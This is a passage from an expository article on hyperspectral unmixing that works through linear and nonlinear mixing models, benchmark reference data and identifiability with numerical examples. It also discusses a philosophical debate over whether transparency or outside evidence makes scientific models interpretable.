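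The constraints matter most when the model does not match the pixel. A pixel of (0.23, 0.26, 0.42) lies on the same line, but beyond the soil end. Without the rule against negative abundances, the best fit is −20% vegetation and 120% soil, which matches the pixel exactly but is physically impossible. With the rule, the best fit is 100% soil, and the prediction misses by 0.02 to 0.04 in each band. This misfit is useful because it suggests that the soil in the pixel differs from the soil in the table.

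The sum-to-one rule is more controversial. Gimenez Zapiola and colleagues report that critics object to it because the list of materials may be incomplete and a material's spectrum can vary. Many analysts drop the rule, but Bioucas-Dias and colleagues are unsure whether this is better than treating the missing material as part of the model's error.

Suppose the patch is 60% vegetation, 30% soil and 10% water, but the table doesn't include water. If the water reflects nothing in these bands, the pixel is (0.09, 0.39, 0.30). Fully constrained least squares returns about 61% vegetation and 39% soil, so it counts nearly all of the water as soil. Without the sum-to-one rule, the answer is 60% vegetation and 30% soil, and the analyst can infer from the missing 10% that something else is there. The relaxed version is this accurate only because the water reflects nothing. A bright unlisted material,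 such as a metal roof, would distort both answers.

### A comparison with principal component analysis

Analysts often use principal component analysis, a statistical method, to compress hyperspectral images. It starts from the average spectrum of the scene and finds the direction in which the pixels differ most from that average. This direction is the first component. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. Each pixel is the average plus a sum of the components, each multiplied by a number called a score.

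This has the same additive form as the mixing model, and it can represent data with very few components. When Keshava and Mustard applied it to the 144 usable bands of an aerial image of a coast, four components accounted for more than 99% of the energy in the data.

When it is applied to a scene in which every pixel is a mixture of the table's vegetation and soil, and the scene averages half of each, the average spectrum is (0.125, 0.40, 0.35) and the only component is roughly (−0.56, 0.74, −0.37). The example pixel has a score of 0.027. Multiplying the component by the score and adding the average gives back (0.11, 0.42, 0.34), so a single number describes the pixel as accurately as the abundances do.

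Interpreted as a spectrum, though, the component would describe a material that reflects −56% of the red light that hits it, and no such material exists. The signs are also arbitrary, since another program could reverse all of them, report a score of −0.027 and be equally correct.

In any scene, at most one component can be positive in every band, however many materials are on the ground. The components are at right angles to each other, so multiplying any two band by band and adding the products must give exactly zero. If both were positive in every band, the sum would be above zero.

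The component has a meaning here because it points from soil towards vegetation, but only someone who already knew the two spectra would recognise this. Principal component analysis uses the directions that preserve as much variation as possible, and Keshava and Mustard warn that this may not keep the information needed to detect rare objects. For example, a few pixels of an invasive plant might hardly affect the components.

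Forcing the components to be positive would remove the impossible reflectances, but it would not ensure that each component represents a single material. A blend of 80% grass and 20% soil also has a positive spectrum, and whether the data can rule out such blends is a separate problem. Writing a model as a weighted sum, even of positive curves, is not enough to give its parts a physical meaning.

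### Parts that someone can measure separately

The parts of the mixing model have this meaning because people can check them without using the model. A geologist can check a soil endmember by collecting some of the soil and measuring its spectrum, or by looking it up in a spectral library. A surveyor can check an abundance by measuring how much of the patch is grass. Nobody can check a principal component this way, because it isn't a material they can sample.

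Spectral libraries are useful because, according to Shaw and Manolakis (2002), a sufficiently broad spectrum can "in principle" identify any material. But Bioucas-Dias and colleagues mention calibration problems when laboratory conditions differ from those in which the image was taken. An analyst can avoid this mismatch by estimating endmembers from the image itself, but then needs other evidence to call one of the curves "soil".

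Abundances are harder to check, since few people have measured the exact share of every material in thousands of pixels. In *A laboratory-created dataset with ground-truth for hyperspectral unmixing evaluation*, Zhao, Chen and He (2019) built scenes whose composition they already knew. They printed checkerboards of magenta, yellow and cyan squares about 0.2 millimetres wide and photographed them with a hyperspectral camera whose pixels covered 0.86 millimetres, so every pixel contained several squares. They took the endmembers from separate images of solid blocks of each colour and the true abundances from the printed pattern.

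Fully constrained least squares did well on most of the ten patterns. For one that was 22% magenta, 22% yellow and 56% cyan, the average estimates were 22%, 20% and 58%. The typical (root-mean-square) error was between 1.6 and 4.9 percentage points on nine patterns and 8.0 on the tenth, an equal mixture of magenta and yellow, which the method estimated as 60% and 40%. The researchers had designed these scenes to match the model's assumptions, so the results show that the abundances can measure area when light behaves as the derivation requires, but not how often that happens outdoors.

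Many studies use weaker tests. Zhao and colleagues criticise the common practice of testing an algorithm on artificial data generated by the mixing model it is based on. They also note that a method can reproduce the measured spectra well without getting the abundances right. Principal component analysis is an extreme case, since it reproduced the example pixel perfectly without estimating any abundances. Gimenez Zapiola and colleagues found in their review that researchers seldom use data to test the assumptions behind unmixing, and seldom quantify the uncertainty of their results.

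### Is the evidence more important than the transparency?

If the meaning of the parts depends on outside evidence, perhaps that evidence makes the model interpretable more than its construction does. Sullivan (2022) makes a general argument of this kind in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*. She distinguishes understanding a model from using it to understand something in the world. In her view, the main limit on the second is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to represent.

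Sullivan's first example is a simulation of a neighbourhood that Thomas Schelling described in 1971, having first played it out with two types of coin on a checkerboard. A coin moves to the nearest free square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other type, and after enough moves the board is segregated. Sullivan argues that this showed only how segregation could arise from individual preferences. Although the model was completely transparent, it did not explain segregation in any actual city until researchers tested it, about twenty years later, and found limited evidence that such preferences influence where people live.

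She then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque:

- One network classifies photographs of moles as healthy or cancerous. Doctors already know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to melanoma, so Sullivan thinks the network can help them understand why certain moles need a biopsy. It was trained mainly on white skin, which limits this to some patients.
- Another, called deep patient, learned from the records of about 700,000 people and predicts 78 medical conditions. It did unexpectedly badly on uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected that this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the frequency of tests did not help to separate patients. Sullivan takes this as a sign that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions rather than disease.
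- A third predicts from dating-site photographs whether someone is gay or straight. Given five pictures of each person, it scored 91% for men and 83% for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but the network also used grooming and the way people pose for such pictures, which have nothing to do with hormones.

The three are equally opaque but differ in how much they help people understand, so Sullivan concludes that opacity cannot explain the difference.

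Her argument fits the mixing model well. Zhao and colleagues also tried fully constrained least squares on coloured sands they stirred together, where light can bounce between grains, and the typical error rose to as much as 29 percentage points. The equation was as easy to read as before, but it no longer described how the light behaved.

Critics agree that a model needs evidence linking it to the world, but they think its inner workings matter too. Sullivan compares the hidden details of a network to how a computer calculates a factorial, which a climate scientist can ignore. The critics reply that the climate scientist knows what a factorial is, whereas nobody has a short description of the function that a large network computes. In addition, Schelling chose the rules of his model, while a network acquires its rules in training.

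They add that the two kinds of uncertainty overlap. To find out whether a network relies on disease or on doctors' habits, researchers have to learn something about which features it uses, which is knowledge about the model. The deep patient example seems to support them. The poor results on diabetes mattered because they gave the developers a clue to what the network was doing.

Some of the disagreement is about the word "understanding". The critics do not dispute that networks can suggest hypotheses and reveal correlations. In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart asks for more, namely an understanding of why something is the case. For this, a person must accept an explanation with good reason and be able to draw inferences from it, and the explanation must be correct, at least in its main respects. Beisbart's main objection to ordinary deep networks is that scientists typically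 do not know whether the networks contain an explanation at all, but he allows that scientists can use a network to find information that goes into one.

The mixing model can meet these conditions. The example pixel has a near-infrared reflectance of 0.42 because 60% of the ground reflects half of this light, the other 40% reflects three-tenths of it, and the sensor adds the two. This explanation also supports inferences about other cases. If grass spread over another tenth of the patch, the near-infrared reading would rise by 0.02 and the red reading would fall by 0.015.

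Beisbart cites a test by the philosopher Henk de Regt, who calls a theory intelligible to people who can draw inferences from it without exact calculation. A reader who remembers only that leaves are dark in red light and bright in near-infrared can predict the direction of change in both bands. Evidence is still needed to determine whether the explanation is correct for a particular field.

Jensen (2026) argues instead, in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, that machine-learning models already have an empirical link to the world because they are grounded in data, but that scientists don't know the causal mechanism behind the patterns the models find. On this account, the linear mixing model is in nearly the opposite position, because its mechanism is explicit but it is uncertain whether that mechanism operates in the scene.

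Sullivan herself notes in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, a reply to other critics, that machine-learning models start from data instead of from a theory or hypothesis. Transparency is therefore more useful than her Schelling example suggests, because although it cannot replace evidence, it can show people which evidence to collect. The derivation of the mixing model gives a user a list of things to check: whether the materials lie in separate areas, whether the light bounces only once, whether the table includes every material, and whether each spectrum is stable across the scene. A user of an opaque network can still compare its fractions with what is on the ground, but if they are wrong, she has no comparable list of possible causes.

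### The model against the criteria

The table compares the mixing model with known endmembers to principal component analysis, first on the four criteria for intrinsic interpretability and then on Lipton's three properties of transparency.

| Criterion | Linear mixing model | Principal component analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Does its readable form exist before fitting? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the reading come from the model itself? | Yes | Yes |
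| Is the reading guaranteed to be faithful? | Yes | Yes |
| Can a person follow it? | The arithmetic and its meaning | The arithmetic |
| Can a person work through it by hand? | Only with few bands | Only with few bands |
| Does every part have a meaning? | Yes | Not without outside knowledge |
| Is the fitting procedure well understood? | Yes | Yes |

The mixing model's equation is short, but working through it by hand can take a long time. The three-band example takes a minute or two. Predicting one pixel of the 156-band Samson image takes 468 multiplications, or 39 minutes at five seconds each, which is almost as long as the regression with 500 inputs. In practice, an analyst would plot the three endmembers and the pixel on one graph and compare the curves, which works because the same three fractions apply in every band.

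When the endmembers are known, least-squares fitting has a single best answer as long as no endmember is a combination of the others with weights that add up to one. In blind unmixing, where the endmembers must also be estimated, a single best answer is not guaranteed in general.

The two methods are equally intrinsic by the criteria of timing, source and faithfulness, although one gives fractions of ground and the other gives scores on curves that no material could have. Those criteria therefore cannot explain why specialists find the mixing model so easy to interpret. They find it easy because the model has what Lipton calls decomposability: every part of it has a meaning, which here comes from optics.

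The guarantee of faithfulness covers only the model's own calculation. In the pond example, 39% soil was faithful to what the model computed, but the true figure was 30%.

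## What do the readings mean when the physics is wrong?

The analyst misread the pond pixel because her table lacked a material. Even with a complete table, she could have misread it if light had bounced between materials or the soil's spectrum had varied across the scene. The linear model accounts for neither effect, but it would still have returned fractions that add up to one.

### Light that bounces between materials

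Under a tree, some sunlight reflects off a leaf, lands on the soil and then travels to the sensor. Both surfaces absorb part of it. If leaves reflect 50% of near-infrared light and soil reflects 30%, only 15% of the light on this route survives. Bilinear models add this two-bounce light to the linear sum. For two materials, the generalised version that Chen and colleagues describe is

y = a₁e₁ + a₂e₂ + βa₁a₂(e₁ ⊙ e₂) + n

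Here ⊙ multiplies the two spectra band by band, and β sets the strength of the interaction. According to *Image Processing and Machine Learning for Hyperspectral Unmixing* (2023), an older bilinear model performs poorly on pixels that are linear mixtures. The generalised model can handle them because it becomes linear when β is zero.

An analyst who ignores the extra light will misestimate the previous section's pixel of 60% vegetation and 40% soil. With β at 1, the pixel's three reflectances rise from (0.11, 0.42, 0.34) to about (0.11, 0.46, 0.37). Fully constrained least squares then returns 65% vegetation, and its predicted spectrum differs from the measured one by up to 0.034.

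Zhao and colleagues created this kind of light in the laboratory by standing a plastic board beside their printed colour squares. They gave the linear method the spectra of the three colours and the board. For a square printed only in magenta, it returned 21% magenta and 79% board. They then dropped the board's share and rescaled the colour shares to add up to 100%. On five mixtures, the linear method's typical error ranged from 6 to 36 percentage points, against 6 to 14 for a bilinear model. But a linear method without the sum-to-one rule did almost as well, with errors of 7 to 14 points. The bilinear model's advantage is therefore weak evidence that its extra term accounted for the bouncing light.

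### Grains mixed closely together

In sand or powdered rock, light can bounce among many grains before it escapes. Hapke's model, a standard description of this process, starts from the single-scattering albedo, the fraction of light hitting a grain that the grain scatters rather than absorbs. Drumetz, Chanussot and Jutten (2019) explain in *Spectral Unmixing* that albedo is a property of the material, whereas reflectance also depends on the angles of the light and the sensor. When grains mix, their albedos average linearly but their reflectances do not.

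The full model needs measurements that analysts rarely have. A simplified version assumes round grains that scatter light equally in all directions. With the light and the sensor directly overhead, it gives

r = w / (1 + 2√(1 − w))²

where r is reflectance and w is albedo. The table applies it to a bright material, a dark one and an equal mixture of the two.

| | Albedo | Reflectance |
|---|---|---|
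| Bright material | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Dark material | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Equal mixture | 0.745 | 0.18 |

The linear model predicts a reflectance of 0.39 for the mixture, halfway between the reflectances of the two materials. The measured value is only 0.18, so the model gives the bright share as (0.18 − 0.09) / (0.69 − 0.09), or about 16% when calculated with unrounded reflectances. An analyst who first converts the reflectances to albedos gets the correct answer, 50%.

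The dark grains have so much influence because light meets many grains on its way out. About 90% of the light remains after ten bounces off bright grains, but only 3% remains if five of those bounces are off dark grains. The effect is much weaker when both materials are dark, and Drumetz and colleagues find the formula close to linear for albedos up to about 0.5. If the two materials had albedos of 0.30 and 0.10 in a band, the linear model would estimate the first material's share of the same mixture at 46%.

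Zhao and colleagues' coloured sands show the same pattern. The linear method estimated that a mixture of half white and half blue was 27% white, and that a mixture of white and three other colours in equal parts was only 2% white. Hapke's model overestimated the white in both, at 59% and 33%, but it was more accurate than the linear method on 12 of the 14 mixtures. Its average error was about 9 percentage points, compared with 16 for the linear method.

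A less physical method, K-Hype, did better than Hapke's model on seven of the 14. It adds a flexible mathematical function to the linear sum and does not describe grains. But it was less reliable, with an error of 36 points on one mixture of blue and white.

### A fraction of what?

Even a correct fit of Hapke's model may not give the fraction the user wants. The linear model's abundances are shares of area, whereas Hapke's model weights each material by its scattering cross-section, which for large grains depends on the area they present to the light. Smaller grains present more area for their volume.

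Suppose a powder contains 5 grams of each of two materials. The first has a density of 2 grams per cubic centimetre and grains 0.1 millimetres wide. The second has twice the density and grains twice as wide. The first material makes up 50% of the powder by mass, 67% by volume and, if the grains have the same shape, 80% by cross-section. A mine that sells by weight needs the percentage by mass, but an analyst using Hapke's model would get the percentage by cross-section and would need the densities and grain sizes to convert it.

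Zhao and colleagues avoided the problem by sieving their sands to a nearly uniform grain size of about 0.3 millimetres, which makes the shares by volume and by cross-section almost equal. Grain sizes vary more in natural soils, so the two shares can differ.

### Powders with known recipes

Koirala, Rasti and colleagues (2023), in *A Multisensor Hyperspectral Benchmark Dataset For Unmixing of Intimate Mixtures*, made a larger test from five powders used in building materials. They prepared 325 mixtures of two to five powders, varying the proportions in steps of one-seventh by mass, and used the powders' densities to convert mass fractions to volume fractions. X-ray measurements indicated that the samples were evenly mixed.

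Both the linear model and Hapke's model were badly wrong. For many mixtures of three powders, their estimates left out one of the powders entirely. The errors also depended on the instrument. At longer infrared wavelengths, both models underestimated a powder called mixed clay when the data came from one camera, and calcium hydroxide when the data came from another. Someone who had only one of these cameras might take the models' agreement as confirmation that their estimates were right.

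Koirala, Das and colleagues later compared three linear and five nonlinear methods on the same samples, using data from four instruments (*A Critical Comparison of Linear and Nonlinear Unmixing for Intimate Mixtures*). The table gives the typical error of the abundances in percentage points.

| Method | Mixing model | AisaFenix | ASD | PSR-3500 | sCMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully constrained least squares | Linear | 19.3 | 21.3 | 18.1 | 29.3 |
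| NMF-QMV | Linear | 22.1 | 21.4 | 14.6 | 17.4 |
| MiSiCNet (neural network) | Linear | 28.9 | 27.3 | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| PPNM | Bilinear | 22.8 | 33.1 | 20.3 | 22.6 |
| LR-NTF | Bilinear | 57.0 | 30.1 | 39.4 | 34.0 |
| MAC-U (autoencoder) | Bilinear | 20.5 | 12.7 | 19.0 | 20.5 |
| MLM | Multilinear (many bounces) | 19.0 | 12.6 | 17.9 | 32.3 |
| Hapke | Closely mixed grains | 21.1 | 33.5 | 18.7 | 29.1 |

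These errors are very large. Guessing "20% of each powder" for every sample, without using the spectra, would give an error of about 21 points. Hapke's model, the only one of the eight designed for such powders, had a clearly lower error than that guess on just one instrument. It did better than ordinary least squares only on the sCMOS camera, by about a tenth of a point.

The results do not show that Hapke's model is useless for powders. The researchers point out that real grains are seldom round, and that the model also fails when grains are about as small as the wavelength of the light. They sieved out grains wider than 0.2 millimetres but did not make the rest equal in size, so some of the error may come from comparing shares of cross-section with shares of volume. The study also ran every method with default settings and made it estimate the endmembers. Having to estimate them was a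 limited handicap, because the data included the five pure powders and most methods could find them.

A linear method, NMF-QMV, gave the best abundances on two of the instruments, even though its endmembers (the curves labelled as powders) were further from the true spectra than those Hapke's model used. Perhaps its incorrect endmembers partly made up for its incorrect mixing model. If so, a user could not trust both the abundances and the endmembers just because one had passed a test.

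### One material, many spectra

The linear model can also fail when light bounces only once, because a material rarely has a single spectrum. *A Two-step Linear Mixing Model for Unmixing under Hyperspectral Variability* (Haijen, Koirala and colleagues, 2025) notes that even leaves from the same tree can have widely different spectra, depending on their pigments, structure and water content. Spectra also change with the season, atmosphere, lighting and slope of the ground. By Hapke's formula, a dark material looks about 50% brighter when the light and the sensor are both at 45 degrees than when they are overhead.

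The measuring equipment also introduces differences. In Koirala and colleagues' laboratory, two handheld instruments typically recorded the same sample at different overall brightness. Their sensors were only a few centimetres from the powder, so small differences in sample height changed the measured brightness. At 5 centimetres, a surface 3 millimetres too far away would look about 11% darker.

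A simple remedy is the scaled linear mixing model, which multiplies the whole mixture by a brightness factor for each pixel. Suppose a slope dims the pixel of 60% vegetation and 40% soil by a fifth. Fully constrained least squares returns 51% vegetation. Under the scaled model, the analyst drops the sum-to-one rule and gets 48% vegetation and 32% soil. She then takes their total, 0.8, as the brightness factor and divides both by it, which restores 60% and 40%.

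The same remedy would worsen the reading for the pond pixel, where dropping the rule gave 60% vegetation and 30% soil. The scaled model would treat the missing 10% as an effect of dim light and give 67% vegetation and 33% soil, although the missing part was water.

More elaborate models give each material its own brightness factor in each pixel. Drumetz and colleagues derive such a model from Hapke's for dark materials, where changing the angle scales all the bands by nearly the same amount. They also report that these factors can account for some nonlinear mixing. This makes the model more versatile but the factors harder to interpret, since a factor meant to describe the lighting may also include the effect of light that bounced between materials.

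### Where the reference answers come from

Nobody knows the true proportions of the materials in an outdoor scene. Researchers still report abundance errors for three standard images: Samson, Jasper Ridge in California, and Urban, which shows part of Copperas Cove in Texas. Some recent papers, including *Polyhedral Unmixing* (2026), describe the reference abundances for these images as ground truths.

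*Hyperspectral Unmixing* (Zhu, 2017) explains how to make such references. An analyst decides which materials the scene contains and usually picks a spectrum for each from the image by hand. *Structured Sparse Method for Hyperspectral Unmixing* (2014) reports that the spectra chosen for Urban and Jasper Ridge had to be very similar to library spectra. Zhu says people cannot estimate the abundances by eye because they cannot tell 30% of a material from 40%, so an algorithm calculates them by unmixing the image with the chosen spectra. The analyst compares the result with published pictures and with their own understanding of the scene, and may change the settings and try again.

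The choice of materials matters a great deal. Urban has three references, with four, five and six endmembers. The six-endmember version divides "asphalt road" into asphalt and soil, and "roof" into two kinds. *Hyperspectral Unmixing Hierarchies* finds more detailed structure in Jasper Ridge than its usual four materials, and notes that a shorter list leaves more variation within each material. Samson also has more than one reference. In *Entropic Descent Archetypal Analysis for Blind Hyperspectral Unmixing*, Zouaoui, Muhawenayo and colleagues (2022) chose a reference whose abundance maps had sharper details than those of the one used in an earlier study.

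Zouaoui and colleagues state that the reference abundances for all three scenes came from fully constrained least squares. Zhu's instructions also allow other algorithms, but the basic procedure assumes linear mixing. A researcher who used the same endmembers and method would reproduce the reference exactly, regardless of what was on the ground.

The test is less circular for a method that has to find its own endmembers. When Zouaoui and colleagues combined fully constrained least squares with an automatic endmember search, the errors were 9 points on Samson, 19 on Jasper Ridge, and 26 and 22 on two versions of Urban. Comparing a method with the references can therefore show how well it recovers an analyst's description of the scene, but not whether linear mixing is correct. If light bounces between the trees and the soil at Jasper Ridge, a nonlinear method that finds the true fractions will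 be marked wrong in every pixel where the linear model was wrong.

### Choosing the physics pixel by pixel

A scene can include bare ground that mixes linearly and trees that do not. Bioucas-Dias and colleagues describe early methods by Close and Gader for closely mixed materials, one of which treats each pixel as either linear or nonlinear. The other allows both kinds of mixing in the same pixel. Pacheco, Granitto and Cabral (2026), in *Physics-Guided Regime Unmixing*, also allow a gradual choice, and try to make the reasons for it readable. Their model predicts each pixel as

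linear mixture + ξ × nonlinear correction

where ξ is between 0 and 1. The correction is a blend of three models: the generalised bilinear model, Hapke's model, and the post-nonlinear model (PPNM in the earlier table), which adds a multiple of the linear mixture's square. To set ξ, the method calculates a weighted sum of features such as the curvature of the spectrum, a vegetation index and measures of texture, then squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. A user can see how much each feature contributed.

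The method reproduced the spectra of Samson, Jasper Ridge and Urban much more closely than the linear model did. On Samson, the relative error fell from 0.495 to 0.052. At Jasper Ridge, ξ was high over dense vegetation and low over water, as a physicist would expect.

But Pacheco and colleagues report only how well the method reproduces spectra, and all the methods they compared used the same procedure to estimate abundances. The results therefore do not show that the abundance estimates improved. The comparison with nonlinear models is also weak. The bilinear and post-nonlinear models had larger root-mean-square errors than the linear model on all three scenes. Both include the linear model as a special case, so neither could have done worse if the researchers had fitted it to minimise that error.

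The paper cites the correlation between ξ and the improvement in fit, which is above 0.90 in every scene, as evidence that ξ is physically meaningful. A high correlation is not surprising, because training rewards that improvement and the improvement must be zero when ξ is zero. It could arise even if the linear model had fitted badly for another reason, such as leaves with unusual spectra. The features explain why the method applied the correction in a given pixel, but they don't show whether light bounced there. Pacheco and colleagues call their results preliminary and have not yet tested the method's components separately.

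### Are a readable model's errors easier to detect?

The most obvious warning sign is the gap between the measured and predicted spectra, but its size is a poor guide to the error in the abundances. In the leaf-and-soil example, the linear model was wrong by 5 percentage points and missed one band by 0.034. Applied to the mixture of bright and dark grains, using both the band with high albedos and the band with low ones, it again returns 16% instead of 50%, an error of 34 points. Yet it misses each band by less than 0.01, which could pass for ordinary noise.

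Haijen and colleagues obtained a similar result with an artificial image in which each material's brightness varied from pixel to pixel. The scaled linear model reproduced the spectra with a typical error of 0.0039. The researchers' more flexible model reduced this to 0.0000002, but the error in the abundances fell only from 7.4 to 6.9 points.

A readable model allows more specific checks. The linear model implies that the fractions are the same in every band, so an analyst can unmix different groups of bands separately and compare the results. For the bright and dark grains, the band with high albedos gives 16% and the band with low albedos gives 46%. These cannot both be the share of the ground, and anyone who knows Hapke's formula would suspect closely mixed grains. An analyst with only a network's output of 16% would have no such reason to suspect them.

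The check needs accurate measurements, though. In the darker band, the two materials' reflectances differ by only 0.03, so an error of 0.01 would shift the reading by 33 percentage points. Even a clear disagreement could have another cause, such as a material whose spectrum differs from the one in the table. To find the cause, the analyst may have to collect some of the soil and look at its grains.

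## Is the split into materials unique?

In the examples so far, the analyst knew the endmembers and only had to find the fractions. In blind unmixing she has to estimate both from the image, and she can match every pixel exactly and still get the materials wrong. This can happen even if the light mixes linearly, the camera adds no noise and each material has a single spectrum.

### Two answers that fit equally well

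Suppose a scene contains only the vegetation and soil from the earlier example, whose spectra were (0.05, 0.50, 0.30) and (0.20, 0.30, 0.40). The greenest pixel is 80% vegetation and the barest is 20%. An analyst who has only the image might mistake the spectra of these two pixels, (0.08, 0.46, 0.32) and (0.17, 0.34, 0.38), for those of pure vegetation and pure soil. Every other pixel lies on the line between them, so she can write it as a mixture of the two false endmembers, with fractions that are never negative and add up to one.

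Her reading for vegetation is then

(true fraction − 0.2) / 0.6

A pixel with 60% vegetation comes out as 67%, and one with 20% comes out as bare soil. The predicted spectra match the measured ones perfectly, so she cannot detect the error from the fit. Unmixing different groups of bands separately would not reveal it either, because each group would give the same wrong fractions.

Every linear mixture allows this kind of substitution. If E is the table of endmembers and A is a table of abundances with one column per pixel, the noise-free image is EA. Let T be any invertible matrix, which is a square table of numbers whose effect another table, T⁻¹, can undo. Then

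EA = (ET)(T⁻¹A)

The right-hand side has different endmembers and abundances but gives the same image. In the example, T blends 80% of each material with 20% of the other. A model is identifiable if the data, under the stated assumptions, allow only one set of parameter values. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes the study of identifiability as finding conditions that eliminate most choices of T. It ignores changes that only reorder or rescale the parts, since it makes no difference whether soil comes first or second in the table.

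The physical constraints eliminate some choices. In the example, T⁻¹ would turn a pixel of pure vegetation into 133% vegetation and −33% soil, so a single pure pixel would have ruled out the false pair. The endmembers cannot be negative either. But false endmembers can still lie beyond the true ones, as far out as a "vegetation" that reflects no red light and a "soil" that reflects no near-infrared. Across all the pairs that obey the constraints, the reading for the 60% pixel ranges from 35% to 91%.

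An expert might not notice the false spectra. The angle between two spectra is a standard measure of how much they differ in shape, and the false spectra differ from the true ones by about 0.09 radians on average. For comparison, *NNAEU* (Dabier, Kervazo and colleagues, 2026) tested ten unmixing methods on standard scenes, and the best-ranked method missed the reference endmembers by 0.066 radians on Jasper Ridge and 0.111 on Urban.

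### Pure pixels and the smallest triangle

To choose among the possible answers, analysts often use the minimum-volume rule: they look for the endmembers that form the smallest shape enclosing all the pixels. This shape is a line segment for two endmembers, a triangle for three, and a simplex, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a triangle, for more.

Without noise, the rule works if every material has a pure pixel, meaning a pixel that contains only that material. The pure pixels are the corners of the true simplex, and any smaller simplex would leave one of them out. *Identifiability of the Simplex Volume Minimization Criterion for Blind Hyperspectral Unmixing* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2014) proves that with two materials, the rule works only if both have pure pixels. In the example, the shortest segment containing all the pixels runs from the 20% pixel to the 80% pixel, so the rule selects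 the false pair.

With three or more materials, the rule can succeed without any pure pixels. Imagine an equilateral triangle with a pure material at each corner. A pixel that lacks one of the materials lies on the side opposite that material's corner. Draw the largest circle that fits inside the triangle. If all the pixels lie within this circle, we can rotate the triangle around it and still enclose every pixel. The rotated triangle is the same size, so the rule cannot single out the true one. If the pixels spread out far enough that a rubber band around them would enclose the circle with a little room to spare, the true triangle is the only one of its size or smaller that contains them all. Researchers call such pixels sufficiently scattered.

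The same condition applies to any number of materials, r. The pixels are sufficiently scattered if every list of abundances whose squares add up to at most 1/(r − 1) is a weighted average of abundances that occur in the scene. A further technical requirement excludes borderline cases. For three materials, the limit is 0.5, while the squares add up to 0.33 for an equal mixture and 1 for a pure pixel.

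Lin and colleagues also give a version that is easier to picture. In a scene of grass, soil and water, six pixels are enough if each contains only two materials, each material dominates one mixture with each of the others, and the dominant share is always above two-thirds (70%, for example). With four or more materials, the dominant share only has to exceed half, but the number of pixels rises to 12 for four materials and 20 for five.

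Noise weakens the guarantee. Barbarino, Gillis and Saha (2025), in *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition*, note that however small the noise, there are sufficiently scattered scenes for which the rule's estimates are far from the true endmembers. They prove that the rule tolerates a limited amount of noise if the pixels reach towards the corners by a definite margin. Their bound on the error grows with the square root of the noise, so halving the bound requires cutting the noise to a quarter. The amount of noise the proof allows falls steeply as the number of materials rises, and it is smaller when one material's spectrum is nearly a combination of the others.

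### What can an analyst check?

An analyst cannot tell from the image alone that a pixel is pure. In the example, the 80% pixel is at the end of the line, where a pure pixel would be. To find out, the analyst would have to visit the spot, find a sharper photograph or compare the pixel with a reliable library spectrum. Dabier and colleagues say that real scenes rarely satisfy the pure-pixel assumption.

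Scattering is easier to test, at least in part. *Checking the Sufficiently Scattered Condition using a Global Non-Convex Optimization Software* (Gillis and Luce, 2024) applied the minimum-volume rule to five well-known images and tested whether the estimated abundances were sufficiently scattered. The test can be impractically slow in general, but it took less than 15 seconds on each image because the scenes have few materials. Jasper Ridge, Urban and San Diego airport passed, while Samson and Terrain failed. A failure does not prove that another answer exists, because the condition is sufficient for uniqueness but not always necessary.

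Passing the test also does not prove that the scene contains pure pixels. Gillis and Luce state that the guarantee covers the image reconstructed from the fitted endmembers and abundances, not the ground. The false pair in the example would pass even though the scene has no pure pixels, because under that pair the two extreme pixels come out as 100% vegetation and 100% soil.

The remaining option is to take the endmembers from another source, which fixes E and leaves no freedom to choose T. A spectral library can supply them, but it usually contains many more materials than the scene, and some have nearly identical spectra. For example, Zhu notes that variants of the clay mineral kaolinite have very similar spectra at Cuprite, a mining area in Nevada that researchers often use as a test scene.

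*MiSiSUn* (2026) compares several library-based methods on Cuprite. The older methods divided the abundances among so many library entries that each map showed very low values. The newer ones, limited to 12 endmembers, produced more meaningful maps, but their results still differed. One matched the library spectrum of kaolinite perfectly, while another returned a spectrum of zeros for it. The paper suggests that a mismatch between the library and the image may explain some of the remaining errors.

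### How many materials are there?

Most of these results also assume that the analyst knows the number of endmembers. The analyst can estimate it by counting the directions in which the pixels vary by more than the noise, then adding one. Mixtures of two materials vary along a line, which is one direction, so the estimate is two.

Estimates of the number of materials vary widely. *Estimating the Intrinsic Dimension of Hyperspectral Images Using an Eigen-Gap Approach* (2015) applies five counting methods, two of them at three settings each, to real images. For Cuprite, where a geological map shows at least 18 minerals, the estimates range from 18 to 31. For a French woodland with 12 recorded plant species, they range from 9 to 42. Noise also causes the methods to miss materials. In simulated images with 15 minerals and a signal about 30 times as powerful as the noise, they found between three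 and eight.

The count can also be too high for physical reasons. If light bounces between the vegetation and the soil, their mixtures lie on a curve instead of a line. A curve varies in two directions, so the method would count three endmembers in a scene with two materials.

Researchers who choose the number of endmembers by judgement also disagree. Zhu reports that different papers use 10, 12 or 14 for the same part of Cuprite, and warns that this may make their results differ.

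### Different starts, different answers

Even when a problem has a unique best answer, an algorithm may not find it. The smallest simplex is too hard to find exactly in general, so practical methods start from a guess and improve it step by step. Different starting guesses can lead to different results.

Książek, Głomb and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Autoencoder Training Performance for Hyperspectral Unmixing with Network Reinitialisation*, measured the effect of starting weights by training autoencoders 100,000 times on Samson and Jasper Ridge. They tried 40 combinations of network settings and methods for generating the weights. For each combination, they generated 50 sets of starting weights and trained the network 50 times from each set, which let them separate the effect of the weights from other randomness in training. In one Samson experiment, between 54% and 70% of the pairs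 of sets led to significantly different errors, depending on how the weights were generated.

Some failures came from units that output zero for many or all pixels. In simple autoencoders, if a unit in the encoder's last layer always outputs zero, a material is missing from the entire map.

Many newer networks start from endmembers estimated by another algorithm. In *Hyperspectral Unmixing with 3D Convolutional Sparse Coding and Projected Simplex Volume Maximization*, Panda, Kundu and colleagues (2025) point out that the usual choice, vertex component analysis, includes a random step, so its endmembers change from run to run and the network's results vary with them. They use an algorithm with no random step instead.

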